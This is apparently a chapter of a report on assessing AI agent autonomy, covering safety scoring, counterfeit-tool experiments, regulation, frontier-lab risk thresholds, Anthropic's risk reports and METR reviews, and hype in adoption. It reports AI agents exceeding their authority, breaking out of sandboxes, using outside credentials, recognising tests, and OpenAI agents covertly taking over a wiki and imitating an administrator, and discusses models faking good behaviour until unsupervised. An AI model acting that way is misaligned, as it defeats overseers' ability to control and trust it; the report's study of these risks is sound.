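The raters look for specific settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". If the refund agent ran on AutoGen, its move from drafting refunds to paying them unsupervised might appear as a change in this one setting, and an inspector could find it before the agent paid anyone. Inspection is also easy enough to repeat for every new version, and it can't cause an accident.

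Agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, arguably the most important attribute. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, which makes it hard to see everything the agent can do. Even when human input is set to "always", an agent may continue after a delay if its developer has configured an automatic reply.

The refund agent's code doesn't show everything that affects its risk. The payment provider might enforce the spending limit, for example, and employees might not read what they approve. Cihon and colleagues also note that inspecting code misses behaviour that emerges only in use, including how the agent responds to users and affects its surroundings. They leave comparing the code scores with running agents to future work, so the scores describe how a developer configured an agent, and there is no evidence yet on how well they predict harm.

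They also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings for supervision. One exception, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protected container that AutoGen used by default. A framework's defaults may therefore determine the level of autonomy for many deployers who never consciously chose one.

### Scoring how often and how badly an agent breaks rules

Behavioural tests run the agent and record what it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with disturbances, knows when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm. Their safety score is:

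**safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]**

A violation is a breach of one of the task's rules, such as a ban on changing a booking without authorisation. Violations of low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a task with several violations takes the weight of the most severe. The part after the minus sign has the same form as expected loss, but measures severity on this scale instead of in money.

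Suppose one refund agent breaks a rule in 4% of claims, always with medium severity. Its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.98. Another agent breaks a rule in 2% of claims, always with high severity, and its score is 1 − 0.02 × 1, also 0.98. If "high" means publishing customers' bank details, the shop should strongly prefer the first agent. A deployer can partly solve this by replacing the severity weights with estimated losses. It should also look at frequency and severity separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare catastrophes, but multiplying frequency by severity can hide them too.

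Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. For the safety analysis, the models handled simulated airline customers' requests for refunds, cancellations and booking changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

The airline test is too small to measure rare violations well. It had 26 usable tasks, each run five times. If an agent committed no severe violation in 130 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and repeating the same tasks gives less information than running 130 different ones would. An AI model judged whether the agents had broken the rules, and it can also make mistakes.

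The other measures help decide how much autonomy to grant. Running the same claim five times shows whether the agent sometimes pays it and sometimes refuses it, and rewording the claim shows whether a customer's phrasing changes the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency had improved little despite large gains in accuracy. They argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that unpredictably fails on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. They suggest requiring minimum scores before an agent leaves its pilot, but don't test whether agents that meet them cause less harm in use.

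### Why a correct result can hide an unsafe action

A test that checks only whether the customer received the right refund would miss an agent that also copied the customer's records to a stranger. Zhang and colleagues had already found that agents overstepped in about a fifth of completed tasks. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the same problem can arise from the software an agent chooses, even when neither the user nor the material the agent reads suggests anything improper.

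The idea of a "functional counterfeit" came from a real case. OpenAI had released a tool for removing personal information from documents, and somebody published a copy that did the same job but also loaded software for stealing information. In the experiments, an agent received an ordinary request, such as transcribing speech or extracting an archive, and had to choose among three similarly named programs. All three produced the same correct output, but one, the counterfeit, also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The agent could inspect the code of all three before running any of them.

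The first study had 180 runs with four models. Every output was correct, but the agent ran the counterfeit in 27 runs (15%). All 27 came from the 60 runs in which the counterfeit was first on the list. In the larger study, with 20 models and 1,500 runs, agents ran the counterfeit 167 times and completed the task every time. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 33%.

Safe and unsafe runs look identical to anyone who sees only the request and the output, so the tester has to record which program the agent ran and what that program did. For the refund agent, this means checking the amount paid, logging tool calls, and watching for unexpected network traffic and file access.

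A model's good record may also depend on the choices available to it. In the larger study, seven models never ran the counterfeit. When Xu and colleagues removed the safe alternatives, those models ran it in 55 of 175 cases (31%), from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. They had apparently avoided the counterfeit because a better program was available, and did not reliably reject it otherwise.

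In the first study, all 27 failures came from runs in which the agent had inspected only one program. Requiring agents to compare all three programs reduced failures from 27 of 60 to none when the harmful code was in the main file. When some of the harmful code was in files that the main file imports, the requirement reduced failures from 34 of 216 to 9 of 216. On two new kinds of task, it made almost no difference (26 of 60 without the requirement and 25 of 60 with it).

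Xu and colleagues deliberately presented the agent with a counterfeit, so a rate of 11% or 15% is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Many deployers can also avoid the choice by giving the agent a fixed list of approved programs. The list doesn't help if an approved program later changes, which is another reason to keep recording what happens during the task.

### What official bodies ask for

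On May 1, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Under their joint guidance, an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and get human approval before any high-impact action. In August, after an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice.

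The guidance also gives a hypothetical example in which a company connects an outside scheduling tool to its customer-support agent and checks the tool's permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the old permissions to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request and separating the agents would make this much harder. The example resembles the failures that Ma and colleagues fixed by passing on each requester's own permissions.

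"Low-risk" means different things in different schemes. ARC puts an unsupervised refund agent in its high-risk tier but allows it with rigorous safeguards. A shop that used ARC's label when applying the joint guidance would have to abandon the agent, even if the agent could refund no more than $5 at a time. Under the guidance, each organisation classifies the risk itself, based on the impact, likelihood and reversibility of the agent's actions.

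The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output, and interrupt its operation. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

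This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones it to December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list. According to the National Law Review, the list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists a date in August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. Technical standards that would help companies comply were also late.

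The EU AI Act's high-risk list probably covers an agent that decides who gets credit, but not an ordinary refund agent. Even for the credit agent, Article 14 sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. The paid testers let through 86% of dangerous commands even though each request was clear and they could refuse it. A company could give its overseers equally clear requests and the power to refuse them, and still prevent little harm. It would therefore need to plant known mistakes and count how many the overseers find.

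Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes it as a set of guidelines for organisations that deploy agents. The guidelines start with assessing and limiting the risks, and hold people ultimately accountable for what agents do. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added examples of how organisations had applied the framework, including when using several agents, using agents from outside suppliers, and guarding against automation bias. These examples can help a company decide what to do, but they don't show that companies following the framework have fewer accidents.

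The joint guidance offers no such evidence either, and states that weak evaluation methods currently make it nearly impossible to validate agents' security reliably. Some of the measures it recommends, such as the permission checks that Ma and colleagues tested, are better supported by evidence than the guidance as a whole. The European duty can't have reduced harm yet because it doesn't apply until December 2027. To measure its effect, lenders in the EU and similar lenders outside it could record harmful decisions and total applications in the same way before and after that date. They would have to start well before the deadline, which Article 14 itself doesn't require.

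## How catastrophic risk from autonomous frontier models is assessed

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, have to consider harms that nobody could compensate for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe of these, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. No AI system has caused such a harm, so assessors can't calculate a rate from past incidents. They have to judge the risk from what a model can do, how it behaves in tests, and whether anyone could stop it.

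### What a catastrophe would require

An AI system can cause a catastrophe through its own actions only if it is able to do great harm, has the access to do it, is disposed or directed to do it, and can act for long enough without effective intervention. A model that knows how to shut down a power grid can't do so if it can only answer an engineer's questions. If the engineer connects it to the grid's controls, the remaining protections are the model's disposition and the operators' ability to step in.

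Autonomy mainly affects the last condition, because an agent that works for days between checks has that long to act. Greater autonomy also tends to come with more access.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss similar conditions but warn against using them as a universal checklist. A person with harmful aims can do great damage with a system that has little autonomy, and a single action may be enough. They also separate a catastrophe from a permanent loss of humanity's future:

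P(E and C) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and E is a permanent outcome such as extinction or irreversible collapse. Q is the probability that humanity avoids every such outcome once C has happened. A separate term covers permanent outcomes that happen without a sudden disaster, such as people handing over so many decisions that they can never regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any of these probabilities, but the formula shows that most evidence gives little support to the conclusion people draw from it. When an agent breaks into a server, for example, we learn a little about P(C) and almost nothing about Q.

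### Accident, misuse and misalignment

In an accident, neither the model nor any person intends harm. With more autonomy, a system can act on an error for longer before anyone notices, and thousands of copies of one model may all make the same error at once. In misuse, a person directs the system to cause harm and it complies. An autonomous system can do work that would otherwise need more people, so an attack that once took a skilled team, any member of which might have refused or gone to the police, may take one person and a set of agents.

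Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The risk from misalignment depends on autonomy more than the risk from accidents or misuse does, because the model needs opportunities to act unchecked. Approval steps don't remove the danger entirely, since a reviewer can miss a subtle flaw in code. Anthropic expects the near-term danger to be greatest inside AI companies, where models could manipulate their successors' training and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of such internal use for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

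Real incidents can be hard to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. To classify the break-ins as misalignment as well as an accident, an investigator would have to show that Claude had good reason to think the systems were real and carried on anyway. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures other issues.

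The delay in finding the incidents matters for the fourth condition, whatever the right label for them is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### Thresholds for autonomy and automated research

Frontier developers publish frameworks that call for extra precautions when a model reaches a stated threshold. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 has two thresholds that involve autonomy. One concerns automated research. The other covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. This second threshold depends partly on use, so a company could keep a model below it by granting less access.

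OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also have thresholds for AI research. DeepMind adds an exploratory one for models that might undermine human control.

| Developer | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reliance, access and some autonomy make it plausible that a model could commit sabotage leading to catastrophe | Public reports on capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
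| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
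| DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates AI progress, or can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| DeepMind, exploratory | A model can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out its undermining human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |

Most of these thresholds concern AI research rather than autonomy in general. OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy only as an area for study, with no threshold. Anthropic concentrates on AI research because it is easier to assess than other fields and because faster AI progress could bring all the other dangers sooner. Its policy also requires a risk report to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if the public never gets access to the model.

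Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

The thresholds differ most in how firmly they bind the developer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own while competitors carry on. OpenAI's framework still called for a halt at "Critical" when it was published, and X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026)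 reports that OpenAI paused some development of its Astra model in August after the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Although that threshold concerns hacking rather than autonomy, the case shows that a threshold can change what a developer does.

It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies in the middle of that interval. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that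 it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

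### Anthropic's finding of low risk and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed misalignment in its models as of mid-July, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous report had rated it "very low".

Anthropic bases the rating on several claims. It considers the models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It is less confident in its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The rating therefore depends heavily on the models being limited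 in ability, well disposed, or both.

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that the low risk rating was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

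This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### Why limited capability is a temporary reassurance

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on capability. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe. If it is capable, there is a 10% chance that it is disposed to cause one, and if it is disposed to, there is a 10% chance that nobody stops it. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The low probability that the model is capable keeps the overall risk small, even though the other two probabilities are alarming.

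If a successor has a 90% chance of being capable and the other numbers are unchanged, the risk rises to 0.9%, which is 90 times as high. To keep it at one in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce the combined chance of a bad disposition and a failure to stop the model from 1% to about 0.011%. But a more capable model may also be better at avoiding a monitor or recognising a test, which could raise the chance that nobody stops it.

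Evidence that capabilities are limited is also becoming harder to get. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its previous threshold for automated research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. They knew the model well, but they were few and were judging their employer's model.

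METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and also could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. But the judgement also relied on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that time horizons had continued to grow quickly since June.

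The July rating may still have been correct. An inspector can truthfully report that a reactor with no fuel is safe, whatever the state of its alarms, but that report won't help anyone decide whether to load the fuel.

### The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, as low. Part of the evidence came from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment with gaps that a model could exploit. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is too large to dismiss, but because the sandbox was weakened, neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model would do this in deployment.

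Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reports that a pre-release version of the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

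If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low rate of violations could reflect the suspicion rather than its usual behaviour. The two results come from different tests, but combining them shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and never broke out in those. All the violations would then fall in the remaining 4%, and the rate there would be 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. Nothing suggests that the true figure is anywhere near that high, but the 3.1% doesn't rule it out.

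However, a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and a cautious model might do so in ordinary work too. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of real jobs, suspicion could not make it behave differently there, and the test results would be a much better guide to its behavior at work. If it suspected a test in only 2% of real jobs, the results would describe how it behaves under a suspicion it rarely has at work. A developer could measure this by searching records of real use for the same suspicion, as long as the model expresses it where someone can read it.

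A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the instructions told Claude that nothing it attacked was real. A model that believes this may take actions it would otherwise refuse, and those actions can cause real damage if the belief is false.

Some test results remain informative despite these problems. Breaking a rule is evidence of a problem even if the model suspected a test, although good behaviour may be only weak evidence of safety. Completing a task proves that the model can do it, but failing may only mean that it did not try. Developers can also test their safeguards without trusting the model. They can instruct a model to evade a monitor, or plant forbidden actions in its work, as Anthropic did to compare its automated check with paid testers. These tests measure how often safeguards catch the evasions that someone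 thought to try, which may not include those a more capable model would use.

### The case for expecting catastrophe

Most people who expect catastrophe from highly autonomous systems don't claim that today's models are malicious. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones.

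The argument for catastrophic risk starts with training, which rewards behaviour that looks good to the people or programs scoring it. Models with different aims can earn the same good scores. Whatever its aims, a model can often pursue them better if it has more resources and isn't shut down. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this tendency is conditional and that a capable system need not seek power. But if a misaligned model does seek power, and is more capable than its supervisors, it has reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Engineers ordinarily rely on learning from failures, but the first serious failure of such a model might leave no chance to learn from it.

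Faster research makes the problem more urgent. Mowshowitz thinks AI could be fully automating its own improvement within about a year, and that such a fast transition would probably kill everyone. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the more limited claim that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because self-improving AI might suddenly become much more capable.

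*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement in November about the risks Anthropic is taking. The signatures are evidence that informed people are concerned, but we can't tell from them which step of the argument is right.

### The case for ordinary safeguards

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI as they have controlled other powerful technologies. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world. A capable system gains power only if people and institutions give it access. They expect organisations to demand evidence of reliability before handing over anything important, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted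 it with a large one.

They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to learn from smaller failures. They prefer familiar protections, such as narrow permissions, monitoring, automatic cutoffs and institutions that can recover from damage. They consider deceptive behaviour by models an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. To protect against misuse, they would strengthen the defences of likely targets instead of relying on the model to refuse.

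Experiments with today's agents give this view some support. In Ying and colleagues' simulations, removing the opportunity to overstep reduced the rate of overstepping to zero without any change to the model. There is less support for the expectation that organisations will wait for evidence. Amazon's engineers gave Kiro their own broad permissions, and PocketOS didn't know what its token allowed. Both incidents were recoverable, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict for failures at this stage.

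The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, falls between the two positions. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to permanently escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation. It also noted that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss of control was, and that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. The findings on Mythos 5.2 suggest that this last problem has grown since.

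### What evidence could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about speed. If automated research runs into bottlenecks, such as slow experiments or a shortage of computing power, developers will have years to find and fix problems. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a fast pace inside one laboratory doesn't show how quickly hospitals or power companies will hand over control to AI systems. Even so, continued acceleration would be strong evidence against the view that developers will have years to fix problems.

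They also differ over whether small failures will give enough warning. According to Moody, by September there had been three major incidents in which agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to share messages about their tasks, and imitated an administrator's account. Those who trust gradual deployment can point out that people found these failures while the damage was still small. Those who expect catastrophe can reply that agents are already getting past their restrictions, and that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before disclosing it, a delay that would have kept other developers from learning from the failure.

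The evidence is thinnest on whether good behaviour carries over to models with more ability and more freedom. An aligned model and a misaligned one waiting for less supervision would both behave well in supervised tests, so more of the same tests do little to distinguish them. Developers could get better evidence by deliberately training some models to hide a harmful aim, then testing whether investigators who haven't been told which models these are can identify them. If investigators could do so reliably with each more capable generation, the case for granting more autonomy would be much stronger. Repeated failures would strengthen the case for keeping both access and autonomy limited.

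## How hype affects decisions to adopt autonomous systems

Most companies that buy an AI agent have less detailed test results than frontier developers do, so they rely heavily on demonstrations, news stories and forecasts. Hype is a mistaken belief, spread through these sources, that a system is more capable or reliable than it is, or that it will arrive sooner than it will. Buyers can also become too pessimistic, and either mistake can lead even a careful deployer to grant a system too much or too little autonomy.

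### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known account of hype comes from the research and advisory company Gartner, which describes five phases in the life of a technology. At the innovation trigger, a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists. The publicity leads to a peak of inflated expectations, with some success stories and many failures. In the trough of disillusionment, experiments disappoint, some producers fail, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products. On the slope of enlightenment, companies learn where the technology helps, and second- and third-generation products appear. At the plateau of productivity, mainstream adoption grows rapidly.

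Few technologies seem to follow this path. Mullany (2016) reviewed Gartner's past charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* and found that only a handful of technologies had moved through the phases even roughly as expected. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. A company that waits to buy a technology until it reaches the slope may therefore never buy it.

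The hype cycle is also too general for decisions about autonomy. It describes expectations for a whole class of technology, while a deployer needs to know how often a particular agent fails at a particular job. Gartner sells advice to the buyers whose expectations it describes, and it reserves its hype cycle research for paying clients. It therefore benefits when buyers worry about moving too early or too late, though that doesn't make its research wrong.

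### Driverless cars, promised and delivered

Many companies forecast between 2015 and 2020 that driverless cars were close. The table compares some of the most prominent forecasts with what followed.

| Date | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk expects Tesla to reach "complete autonomy" in about two years | Tesla starts a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |
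| August 2016 | Ford plans a high-volume level 4 car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford backed, closes in 2022, with no such car on sale |
| September 2016 | Lyft's president expects most Lyft rides to be in autonomous cars within five years | Human drivers still provide nearly all rides in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors plans a large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its Cruise division first charges for driverless rides in 2022, and GM stops funding the service in 2024 |
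| March 2018 | Waymo plans up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, within two years of starting production in 2020 | Waymo provides about 250,000 paid trips a week in April 2025 |
| April 2019 | Musk expects more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla has none in 2020 |

These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they don't show how wrong the average forecast was. They were also more wrong about how widely the technology would work than about whether it would work. In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in a well-mapped part of the Phoenix area, but extending driverless service to many cities took years longer.

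The industry's missed deadlines then led to pessimistic forecasts. In October 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek ran the headline "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. A city that refused robotaxis because of the missed deadlines would have been relying on poor evidence, since a system that arrives late can still be safe.

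### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge a tool even while using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

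The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and to experts working on large projects they knew well. METR (2025) suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true in general. It was much more confident in the finding that people are bad at estimating their own speedup.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out tasks like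 these, on which AI saves the most time, lowers the measured gains.

Self-reported gains from AI are still hard to trust. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with median estimates from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. The gains in value were smaller because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that is quick to build but not very important. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. In seven responses, people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could examine public work from two of these people and was confident that both had exaggerated.

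A deployer could easily make the same mistake about an agent. An employee who reads an agent's work instead of producing their own may feel that the job has become easier even if it takes just as long. To find out whether the agent saves time, the deployer has to time the whole job, including checking and repairing the agent's work.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

A large gain on one task can have a much smaller effect on the final product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone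 brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

Those headline figures slightly exaggerate the gap. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% therefore covers only the first two kinds of tool. The matching figure for commits is 140%, so the gap is still very large.

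Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that comes after the coding, such as review and testing. Suppose coding takes half the time needed for a release. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases rise by only 47%. Even if coding took no time, releases would at most double. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

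The study is limited in that developers chose when to adopt AI, perhaps because they were about to start something new, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. A rise in lines of code is an even weaker guide to output than a rise in commits. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by 20%. This is a reason to be cautious about an estimate by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, who inferred from an eightfold rise in the code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

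The danger is that a manager who sees a smaller gain than promised may stop having code reviewed, since that is the quickest way to get the gain when code is piling up in front of the reviewers. That might be right for a throwaway prototype, but in software that handles payments, it removes the step that catches failures just as the number of changes is rising.

### A score that rose from 2.5% to 41.3%

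Sceptical beliefs can go out of date just as quickly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. Nearly all were real past jobs, and professionals had spent an average of 29 hours on each project. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

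| Date | Best published automation rate | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | Manus |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The first result prompted plenty of scepticism about agents. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". That was accurate for the agents tested, but a company still relying on the figure thirteen months later would have underestimated the best agent's success rate by a factor of more than ten.

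The early score probably understated what the models could do at the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents originally had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But better conditions explain only part of the rise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 17.9% for Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2's immediate predecessor.

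Brand and Burnham also explain that even a perfect score would not mean that agents could replace whole jobs, because the projects are self-contained and mostly visual, and the agent never has to ask a client what they meant or work within a company's policies. Results on ordinary office work are also mixed. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave agents tasks that the research group's staff do regularly. The best models scored 65% on average, although an earlier attempt to automate one researcher's job had failed on every task.

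### Why the remaining failures matter without supervision

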